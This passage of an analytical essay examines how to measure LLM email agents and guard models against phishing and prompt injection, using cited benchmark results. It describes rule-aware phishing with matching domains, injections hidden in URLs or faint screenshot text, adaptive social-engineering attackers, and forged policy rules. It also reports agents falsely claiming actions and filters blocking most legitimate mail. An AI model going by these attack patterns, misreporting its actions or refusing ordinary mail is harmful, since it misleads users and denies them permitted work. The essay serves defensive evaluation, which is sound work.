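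In a very small test, one lucky attack can make safeguards appear to increase the attack success rate. In Anthropic's May test of Opus 4.8 operating a screen, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when the company switched its safeguards on. According to a footnote, there were only 14 scenarios, so the score moves in steps of 7.1 points, and one scenario had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. The 95% Wilson interval around 7 out of 14 runs from 27% to 73%.

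When all n independent attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 300 attacks all fail, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Only independent trials count towards n. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browsing scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, but these tend to fail together, so n is 129 and the upper bound is 3/129, or 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.2%, which the test can't support.

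The bound also covers only attacks of the kind that the testers tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test the agent's automatic safety check against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Counted by scenario, the upper bound is about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack that wasn't among the 72 scenarios and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

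Anthropic similarly warns in its May card that the attacks in its browsing test, which red-teamers developed against Opus 4.7, may miss weaknesses specific to other models. The July test probably reused these attacks, since its figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical to those from May. A zero for a newer model is therefore mainly evidence that old attacks don't work on it.

### Cost per success

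An attacker with a budget cares about what each success costs:

cost per success = (setup cost + cost per attempt × number of attempts) / number of successes

The next table compares three attacks on the accounting firm. The first two use GPT-4o-mini's measured bypass rates for infrastructure phishing and ignore the few cents it costs to have a model write each email. The third assumes that the attacker spends eight hours on rehearsal, valued at $30 an hour, and gets 15 of 20 live emails past the agent. All three rows assume that one in ten of the emails that get past the agent yields a password.

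| Attack | Total cost | Emails that pass | Cost per email that passes | Cost per password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-aware, domain-matching prompt | $10 | 7 of 10 | $1.43 | $14 |
| Rule-aware, prompt that warns about the attack | $10 | 2.3 of 10 | $4.29 | $43 |
| Adaptive, after rehearsal | $250 | 15 of 20 | $16.67 | $167 |

The adaptive attack has the highest success rate but costs the most per password. If a password is worth $100 to the phisher, only the first two attacks are profitable. The better prompt triples the phisher's costs but leaves the attack profitable.

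The answer changes if many companies use the same agent. A phisher who could use one rehearsed attack on 100 firms would spread the $240 of working time across all of them. The cost per password would then fall to about $8, which is less than for either of the simpler attacks. A vendor that supplies the same filter to thousands of customers should therefore expect attackers to put in more effort than they would to attack any one of those customers alone.

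Many published tests can't supply this measure because they report success without the effort behind it, which varies enormously. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a short piece of text. That is 256,000 queries, while the firm's threat model allows 1,000 rehearsals. For an attacker who wants one particular client's records and will pay whatever it takes, the firm should estimate the total cost of a single success instead of the cost per success.

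### Errors in the scoring

Testers must decide whether each attempt succeeded before they can calculate a success rate. When there are thousands of attempts, they usually have a program or another language model score them.

Some models give unreadable answers far more often than others. In 18,000 verdicts per model, Litvak's parser failed 3,633 times on Llama 4 Scout, 1,929 times on Mistral Small 3.2 and never on Qwen3 235B. (His text gives Claude Sonnet the best rate of readable answers, 99.8%, but his table puts it at 97.2%, behind eight other models.) How a test scores unreadable answers can therefore determine a model's ranking. If an agent blocked every email for which Llama gave no readable verdict, and the failures fell evenly on phishing and legitimate mail, it would block at least 20% of the legitimate mail, and its Safetility could never exceed 3%. When other models interpreted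 the unclear answers, Llama's best result in Litvak's test was 85.5% recall and 1.9% false positives. That false positive rate represents 19 emails, so a few misread answers would change it noticeably.

Judging errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and a model acting as judge marks 2% of the failures as successes. The total will be about 25 reported successes, five times the true number. Checking those 25 by hand takes about an hour and removes the false ones.

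Successes that the judge missed are harder to find, because they are among the 975 apparent failures. If a person checks 300 of these and finds no successes, the 3/n rule still allows for up to about 1% of the 975 to be mislabeled. That is almost ten attacks, twice the number of real successes. The firm would need to check nearly all of the apparent failures to be sure.

The attack can also distort the judge's score. If the judge reads the whole exchange, an injection that makes the agent treat an email as safe may have the same effect on the judge, especially if both use the same model. It is safer to have ordinary code check what happened, as Anthropic does in its browsing tests. In the firm's test, a program can record whether the agent opened the link and search the draft replies for the invented client record. Code can't judge whether a chat assistant's answer would help someone build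 a weapon, so tests of safety filters still need a model or an expert to grade the answers. That judge should see only the answer and the question it is grading, without the attacker's wording.

Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. A safety filter has worked when a chat assistant refuses a dangerous request, but an email agent that responds to a phishing email by saying it can't help has only given another unreadable answer. Counting that answer as a block can overstate recall. An agent may also refuse after opening the link, so testers should score what it did instead of what it said.

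An agent that gets lost on a website may never reach the page with the injection, and this can look like a successful defence. If 100 pages contain an injection, the agent reaches 60 of them and 6 attacks work, the success rate is 6% of all injections but 10% of those the agent saw. The 6% figure makes an agent that navigates poorly look safer than a capable one. In its May card, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model had viewed, and for July it selected scenarios in which the model always sees the attack.

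### One row for each attacker

The firm should set out the results for each attacker separately before it combines them. These are Litvak's for GPT-4o-mini with the domain-matching prompt, with Wilson intervals added:

| Emails | Blocked | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, domains differ | 915 of 927 (98.7%) | 97.8% to 99.3% |
| Rule-aware phishing, domains match | 22 of 73 (30.1%) | 21% to 41% |
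| Phishing with text aimed at the model | Not tested | Unknown |
| Phishing revised after each failure | Not tested | Unknown |
| Legitimate mail, main set | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Legitimate mail, domains differ | 72 of 100 (72%) | 63% to 80% |

The 87% Safetility score contains none of this detail. The score would be 97% on ordinary phishing alone and 9% on rule-aware phishing alone. It also leaves out the two untested rows, although the firm's threat model includes both of those attackers.

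Any weighted average also assumes a fixed mix of attacks, but phishers can send more of whatever gets through, so the weights will become wrong soonest for the attacks the filter handles worst. Some of the scores also have different units. Recall against ordinary phishing is the share of phishing emails caught, while an adaptive test gives the share of targets on which the attacker succeeded within a set number of attempts, and the average of the two has no clear meaning. If the firm's partners insist on one figure, the firm should print the weights beside it and show how the figure changes when the share of rule-aware phishing doubles.

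## Comparing models and configurations under each attacker

Even with results for each attacker, a company has to choose its model and configuration together, as two of the models Litvak tested show. The table gives their results with the domain-matching prompt and with his strictest prompt, which tells the model to block an email on any mismatch or doubt. Each cell shows the share of phishing blocked, then the share of legitimate mail blocked.

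| Model | Domain-matching prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 73.1%, 1.1% | 96.7%, 5.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 91.3%, 25.1% | 99.8%, 89.7% |

The best prompt depends on the model. Switching Grok to the strictest prompt adds 23.6 points of recall and 3.9 points of false positives, while the same switch on DeepSeek adds 8.5 points of recall and 64.6 points of false positives. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one choice depends on another.

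The best pair of model and prompt also depends on the attacker. Grok with the strictest prompt blocked 99.0% of the phishing emails whose domains differed, while GPT-4o-mini with a prompt that warns about infrastructure phishing blocked 97.2%. On infrastructure phishing, GPT-4o-mini blocked 76.7% and Grok blocked 67.1%.

### The test matrix

To find the best pair, a company has to test every candidate model with every configuration against each attacker. Suppose the accounting firm has three models and four prompts, which makes 12 pairs. It runs each pair on 200 ordinary phishing emails, 200 emails written for the rule-aware attacker, 100 phishing emails with fixed injections and 300 legitimate emails. A program can collect the resulting 9,600 verdicts without much supervision.

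The adaptive test takes 1,000 rehearsals and several people's time for each pair, so the firm runs it only on finalists. The finalists should be the best usable pairs against each of the other attackers. If the firm picked the three pairs with the highest average score instead, it might get three that do well on ordinary phishing and badly on everything else.

The firm also needs held-out mail for the final measurement, because the best score among many pairs is likely to be partly luck. If all 12 pairs really blocked 90% of phishing, the top scorer could easily reach 94% or 95% on a set of 100 emails.

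The firm should compare each model at its best, because it will use only one model, with whatever prompt suits it. Giving every model the same prompt may not show this. Malik and colleagues gave their three language models equivalent prompts and acknowledged that this doesn't establish the best performance of each. The firm should also spend about the same time on each model's prompt, or the results will partly reflect differences in its own effort.

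Settings other than the prompt are also worth varying. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) describes tests of seven models on phishing websites with different prompts, inputs and temperatures. The test set had 19,131 phishing sites but only 243 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate sites, a measured false positive rate of 5% is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 9%, so small differences between configurations would be hard to see.

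The firm has to repeat the tests whenever the model or the configuration changes. In Litvak's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 2.8% of legitimate mail with the prompt that warns about infrastructure phishing, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash blocked 20.9% with the same prompt. If a vendor offers fixed model versions, the firm should use one and retest before moving to the next.

### Ordinary phishing, by prompt and by model

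Litvak's six general prompts range from very cautious to very permissive. Averaged over the eleven models, they gave these results:

| Instructions in the prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% |
| Be efficient, but separate safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% |
| Treat shared documents and updates as routine | 37% | 32% |
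| Be helpful and avoid being restrictive | 40% | 36% |
| Plain task, no advice | 43% | 23% |
| Save a busy boss's time and skip excessive checks | 55% | 26% |

On average, none of these prompts makes a usable filter. The permissive ones don't even reduce false alarms. The busy-boss prompt let through more phishing than the plain prompt and blocked slightly more legitimate mail. A company that tells its agent to be efficient in the hope of fewer interruptions could therefore get more of both errors.

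The next table gives the results by model. The middle columns are averages over the six general prompts. The last two columns show the best result from three prompts that focus on the sender and link domains: the domain-matching prompt, a version that also tells the model to distrust the email's content, and the strictest prompt. Infrastructure phishing makes up only 7.3% of the attacks here, so the figures mostly reflect ordinary phishing.

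| Model | Recall, general prompts | False positives | Recall, best domain prompt | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 7.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 72.2% | 25.0% | 96.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% | 96.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 9.8% | 81.9% | 0.6% |
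| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% | 32.8% | 96.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.5% | 32.1% | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 46.4% | 19.2% | 84.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 43.5% | 24.6% | 91.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 15.1% | 93.7% | 3.8% |

A buyer who tested only the general prompts would rank GPT-4o-mini last for recall, but with the domain-matching prompt it blocked more phishing than either Claude model did with its best domain prompt. The best of the three domain prompts was the domain-matching one for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one that tells the model to distrust the email's content for GPT-5.2, and the strictest one for Grok 4.1. Litvak developed the prompts on Gemini models and writes that their gains carry over to other models without modification. Recall did improve for most of them, but Qwen and DeepSeek still blocked far too much legitimate mail.

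In Litvak's paper, GPT-4o-mini's bypass rate ranged from under 1% to 97% across the general prompts. However, with the prompt that produced the lowest rate, the model also blocked about 83% of legitimate mail. Its averages imply that with the other five general prompts it blocked only about 20% of phishing and under 2% of legitimate mail. The two extremes are therefore a filter that blocks nearly everything and one that blocks nearly nothing. The domain-matching prompt is better evidence that configuration matters, because it raised recall while keeping false positives low, at least on mail like Litvak's.

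### Whether the prompt matters more than the model

Litvak's averages vary more between models than between prompts, which doesn't support his conclusion that configuration affects security more than any other factor he measured. Averaged over models, bypass ranges from 7% to 55% across the six general prompts, a span of 48 points. Averaged over those prompts, recall ranges from 32.8% to 96.9% across the models, a span of 64 points. The two spans are directly comparable because recall and bypass always add up to 100%.

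He instead compares GPT-4o-mini's 97-point swing with a 37-point span between models. But the 97 points measure bypass, while the 37 measure recall minus the false positive rate. He is also comparing the most extreme model with a set of averages. On recall minus the false positive rate, the general prompts span 21 points and the models span 37.

This doesn't prove that the model matters more than the prompt. A span depends on which options the tester includes, and Litvak included eleven models but only six general prompts. The domain-matching prompt scores about 73 points on recall minus false positives, compared with 19 for the worst general prompt, so including it gives the prompts a span of about 54 points, wider than the models' span. Much of that gain comes from the benchmark's unusually tidy domains. The firm can ignore the general question and look at how much its own 12 pairs differ.

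The 48 points also can't be attributed to the system prompt alone. Litvak writes that he changed nothing else between the general prompts, but his appendix shows that the per-message wording changed too. Each email came with a request to check it for phishing under the cautious prompt, and with a note that the user's boss was waiting for something important under another.

To separate the two, Litvak ran the two-by-two experiment on two Gemini models. These are the shares of phishing that Gemini 3 Flash blocked:

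| | Neutral per-message prompt | Security-minded per-message prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Security-minded system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The average effect of the system prompt is half the sum of its effects in the two columns:

[(98.5 − 52.8) + (85.7 − 67.4)] / 2 = 32.0 points

The average effect of the per-message prompt is half the sum of its effects in the two rows:

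[(67.4 − 52.8) + (85.7 − 98.5)] / 2 = 0.9 points

The per-message prompt added 14.6 points with one system prompt and removed 12.8 with the other. These effects nearly cancelled out, so the average of 0.9 points understates how much the per-message prompt matters. Litvak divides the system prompt's effect of 32.0 points by this average and reports that it is about 36 times as large, but the ratio means little because of that cancellation. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the per-message prompt added 26.0 points with the neutral system prompt and removed 4.7 with the security-minded one.

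Part of the interaction is unavoidable, because the two security-minded prompts together would block 113% of phishing if their effects simply added up. But a ceiling of 100% can't turn a gain into a loss of 12.8 points, so the combination must have changed how the model judged the emails. Litvak gives only recall for this experiment, and the drop may have come with fewer false alarms. The system prompt still has the larger effect in both rows and both columns, though the evidence comes from only two models from one company.

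### Rule-aware attackers

The domain-matching prompt reduced recall on infrastructure phishing by amounts that varied greatly by model. The table also gives Litvak's results for the "warning" prompt, which warns the model about this attack and lets it block an email even when the domains match.

| Model | Domain-matching: other phishing blocked | Domain-matching: infrastructure phishing blocked | Warning: infrastructure phishing blocked | Warning: legitimate mail blocked |
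|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4% | 6.8% | 57.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% | 19.2% | 65.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 30.1% | 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 77.3% | 19.2% | 84.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.8% | 13.7% | 90.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 47.9% | 98.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.1% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78.7% | 35.6% | 94.5% | 51.1% |
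| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 65.8% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 63.0% | 95.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 79.9% |

With the domain-matching prompt, GPT-4o-mini lost the most recall on infrastructure phishing, 68.6 points. Qwen lost only 2.6 points, which could be chance, but it also blocked 43.3% of the legitimate mail. A model that blocks that much mail will catch many infrastructure phishing emails whether or not it recognises them. Litvak calls Qwen effectively immune and suggests using it as a second filter for emails that a first model lets through, but this could make the inbox unusable.

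Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a more useful exception. With the same prompt, it blocked 65.8% of infrastructure phishing and only 4.6% of legitimate mail. Because its recall dropped by 26 points, Litvak lists it among the models that collapsed, but the remaining recall matters more than the size of the drop to a company facing this attacker.

The warning prompt raised recall on infrastructure phishing for every model except Qwen, whose recall on other phishing also fell, from 97.1% to 83.2%. But the models that caught the most infrastructure phishing mostly blocked the most legitimate mail too. Much of the improvement may therefore come from models blocking more mail in general rather than recognising this attack better. Litvak also wrote the prompt after studying how models failed on infrastructure phishing and tested it on the same 73 emails, so recall on new emails could be lower.

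### Explaining the differences between models

Litvak attributes the differences to pre-deployment disposition, the tendencies a model brings from training to any prompt. He describes GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama as calibrated models that treat permission to block as a limited exception. The two Claude models, Mistral and DeepSeek amplify caution, treating permission more like an order. He calls Qwen self-sufficient because it already handles the attack and performs worse with extra instructions.

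These labels summarise the results well, but Litvak derived them from the same results they are meant to explain. To explain a model's behaviour, they should also predict how it responds to new prompts. The general prompts allow a rough check, because a model that tends to amplify caution should probably have blocked more legitimate mail with them too. This holds for the Claude models but not for DeepSeek. With the general prompts, DeepSeek and Grok blocked almost the same share of legitimate mail, 24.6% and 25.0%. With the warning prompt, DeepSeek blocked 79.9% and Grok 15.9%. Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between the false positive rates with the general prompts and with the warning prompt is about 0.54, which is moderate and, with so few models, could be due to chance.

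Results from a single cautious prompt may predict a model's behavior better than an average over six very different prompts. With the strictest prompt, DeepSeek blocked 89.7% of legitimate mail and Grok only 5.0%, the same order as with the warning prompt. Litvak suggests probing a model's tendencies on a small set of emails before choosing its prompt. He hasn't tested this, but someone could classify several new models with one cautious prompt and check the predictions with another.

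Litvak also argues that obedience explains the collapse, since the models that follow the domain rule most faithfully catch the most phishing with mismatched domains and are the easiest to exploit. GPT-4o-mini fits this account, but the other models mostly don't. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked only 65.4% of the phishing with mismatched domains, so it can't have followed the rule very faithfully, but it did worst of all on infrastructure phishing. Across the eleven models, recall on the two kinds of phishing has a positive correlation of about 0.6, whereas it should be negative if Litvak were right.

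Litvak also claims that narrow instructions worsen the performance of models that already detect phishing well. When he replaced the general prompts with the domain-matching one, recall fell from 94.6% to 75.4% on Claude Haiku, from 94.7% to 85.0% on GPT-5.2 and from 96.9% to 90.2% on Claude Sonnet. He suggests that the models began relying on the domains alone.

These losses came with a drop in false positive rates, from 81.2% to 2.6% for Haiku and from 70.2% to 4.6% for Sonnet. Haiku had been blocking four in five legitimate emails, so it was not a strong detector before the narrow instruction, and it is hard to say that the instruction made it worse. A fair test would compare recall at equal false positive rates. For example, each model could give a probability, and the threshold could be set to block 5% of legitimate mail with both prompts.

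### Choosing a prompt for GPT-4o-mini

Suppose the accounting firm has settled on GPT-4o-mini and has to choose between the domain-matching prompt and the warning prompt. The warning prompt is slightly worse on other phishing, blocking 97.2% instead of 98.7%, and much better on infrastructure phishing. If a share s of the firm's phishing is infrastructure phishing, the percentages that get through are:

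domain-matching prompt: 1.3 × (1 − s) + 69.9 × s

warning prompt: 2.8 × (1 − s) + 23.3 × s

The two miss equally many attacks when s is about 3%, and the warning prompt misses fewer when s is higher. The break-even point is approximate because the infrastructure figures come from only 73 emails, but it would stay below 5% even if the prompt's advantage on those emails were 30 points instead of 46.6.

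The warning prompt also blocks 8.2% of legitimate mail instead of 3.8%. If 1 email in 100 is phishing and 20% of the phishing is infrastructure phishing, then in 10,000 emails the warning prompt catches about 8.1 more of the 100 phishing emails. It also blocks about 436 more of the 9,900 legitimate emails, or about 54 for each extra attack it catches.

At the invented prices used earlier, $200 for a missed attack and $5 for a blocked legitimate email, blocking those 54 emails costs $270. That is more than the $200 saved by catching one more attack, so the firm would lose money by switching. The warning prompt saves money at these prices only if infrastructure phishing exceeds about 26% of the total. An attacker who knows the rule would send only infrastructure phishing, and the number of legitimate emails blocked per extra attack caught would then fall from 54 to about 9.

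Changing both the model and the prompt may be a better choice. Grok 4.1 with the strictest prompt blocked 67.1% of infrastructure phishing, compared with 30.1% for GPT-4o-mini with the domain-matching prompt. It also blocked slightly more of the other phishing (99.0% compared with 98.7%), and its false positive rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher. With the same mail as before, the firm would block about 16 more legitimate emails for each extra attack caught, which would cost about $80. It would miss this option if it chose the model first and then looked for a prompt.

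These false positive rates come from Litvak's main set, where legitimate senders almost always link to their own domains. Grok with the strictest prompt could block far more of the firm's legitimate mail, so the firm has to measure false positives on its own mail before relying on this calculation.

### Model-exploiting attackers

Koide and colleagues tested different models and defences against prompt injection, and found that a model's ranking depended on where the attacker put the text. With the minimal prompt, text in the web address fooled GPT-5 20.0% of the time but never fooled Gemma 3 in 200 attempts. GPT-5 was more resistant than Gemma 3 when the text was in the page itself. Koide and colleagues suggest that better vision can make a model more vulnerable, because faint text in a screenshot can only mislead a model that can read it.

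The effect of a configuration also depended on the test. The detailed prompt made Grok 4 Fast easier to fool on the artificial login pages, but on pages based on 25 real phishing sites, the same prompt reduced attack success from 70.2% to 43.6%. The pages based on real sites offered a narrower choice of messages, which may explain the reversal. A company that had read only the first result would have rejected a prompt that might have helped.

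The ranking can also reverse between attackers. Of the three models that Hasan and colleagues tested, Grok-3 did best on phishing rewritten in business language and worst against a single injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. They also tested each model with three prompts. GPT-4o and Grok-3 did best with a minimal prompt, and Claude did best when told to reason step by step. That comparison used only 20 phishing emails, so the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance.

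*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on recent models. The researchers tested agents that can make payments and read their users' accounts. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who impersonated people such as relatives over a long conversation and changed tactics when the agent refused. An attack succeeded if the agent sent money or revealed sensitive information. In a second version, the attacker's messages also contained prompt injections. The table shows attack success rates on 160 tasks in Chinese, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt where the researchers tried both.

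| Model and prompt | Social engineering only | With prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4, safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5, safety instructions | 36.9% | 50.0% |

A buyer who tested only social engineering would choose GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus was much safer once the attacker added injections. The attack success rate against Opus even fell, perhaps because the crude injected commands made the attack easier to detect, as they seem to have done in the tests by Hasan and colleagues.

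Which model is safer also depends on the configuration. Against injections, GLM-5 was safer than GPT-5.4 when neither had safety instructions. When both had them, GPT-5.4 was slightly safer, though by only eight tasks in 160, which may be chance. A tester who measured the safety instructions on GPT-5.4 without injections would report an almost perfect defence, because the attacker succeeded in only one of 160 tasks. When the attacker used injections, the instructions failed in 45% of tasks.

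He and colleagues use five measures, but none covers how often an agent refuses an honest request, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-5.4 with safety instructions recognised the fraud or had become reluctant to pay anyone. They did count how often agents falsely claimed to have done something, such as calling the police. Against social engineering alone, the safety instructions raised that count from 187 to 221 on GLM-5 but lowered it from 64 to 52 on GPT-5.4.

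1Password, which makes a password manager, reports a more uniform benefit from its own benchmark. When it gave every model the same 1,200-word security document, all of them improved, and critical failures fell from 65 to 2. The company built both the document and the test, so it may have written one with the other in mind. The drop in failures also doesn't show how the document affects legitimate work, where the models in Litvak's test differed most.

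### Guard models that take a written policy

Some safety filters, often called guard models, let the deployer change the configuration by rewriting a policy. The model receives the policy along with the content and checks whether the content breaks any of the rules. This is useful only if the model applies the written policy instead of the notion of harm it learned in training.

*LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule and asked the model again, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to judge content against rules, did so only 36% of the time.

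With the full policy, though, DynaGuard and the reasoning version of Qwen had almost the same F1 score (56.6% and 55.1%), which combines recall with the share of flagged items that break a rule. A company that tested both with only one policy would think them interchangeable, but if the company later removed a rule, DynaGuard would often keep enforcing it.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also found that, for filters that check images, recognising unsafe images and responding to a changed policy are different abilities. Larger models responded better to a changed policy but were still far from reliable. Filters that reasoned before answering were often much slower without a proportionate gain in sensitivity to the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) makes the test stricter by requiring a model to name every rule that a conversation breaks, which exposes filters that reach the right verdict for the wrong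 reason.

These tests vary the model and the policy but not the attacker. A model that follows its policy closely may be easier to adjust. It may also be easier to mislead with a forged rule in the content, or harder if it keeps the policy and the content separate. To find out, a tester could run the same jailbreaks against each guard model with several versions of the policy, including one with a rule removed.

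### Where tests are missing

Few studies vary the model, the configuration and the attacker together and also measure false positives:

| Study | Models | Configurations | Attackers | False positives measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 11 | 10 sets of prompts | Ordinary and rule-aware, fixed emails | Yes |
| Koide and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Fixed injections | Yes |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues, contest | 2 | 5 defences | People who adapt | Detectors set to stay below 5% |
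| *AgentPhishing* | 15 | 1 | Fixed, then adapted phishing | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 11 | Safety instructions on 2 models | Adaptive conversation, with and without injections | No |

The contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues comes closest to comparing models under adaptive attackers, and it shows why an attack developed on one model is a poor test of another. Direct instructions worked on Phi-3, but with GPT-4o-mini participants had to make the injected request look like part of its task.

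*AgentPhishing* tests the newest models but gives them all the same instruction. When the attacks adapted to each of its first six models, the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often failed to detect the phishing but complied with it less often than Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5. In an evaluation of nine models, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. A different system prompt might have helped some of them, but nobody has tested this.

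*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests even newer models. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the attack success rates were 11.7% for Claude Opus 5, 14.3% for Kimi K3 and 34.8% for GLM 5.3 Flash. These rates can't be compared with the earlier models' results in *SEA*, because the attacks differ and the rates combine Chinese and English tasks.

No one seems to have published a rerun of Litvak's full set of prompts on newer models. A company could do part of it, since he has released his emails. Testing one current model with all ten sets of prompts takes 20,000 verdicts, and testing it with only the plain, domain-matching and warning prompts takes 6,000. Because the emails have been public since March 2026, a newer model may have seen them in training, so the company should also write new infrastructure phishing emails and compare the model's recall on the old and new ones.
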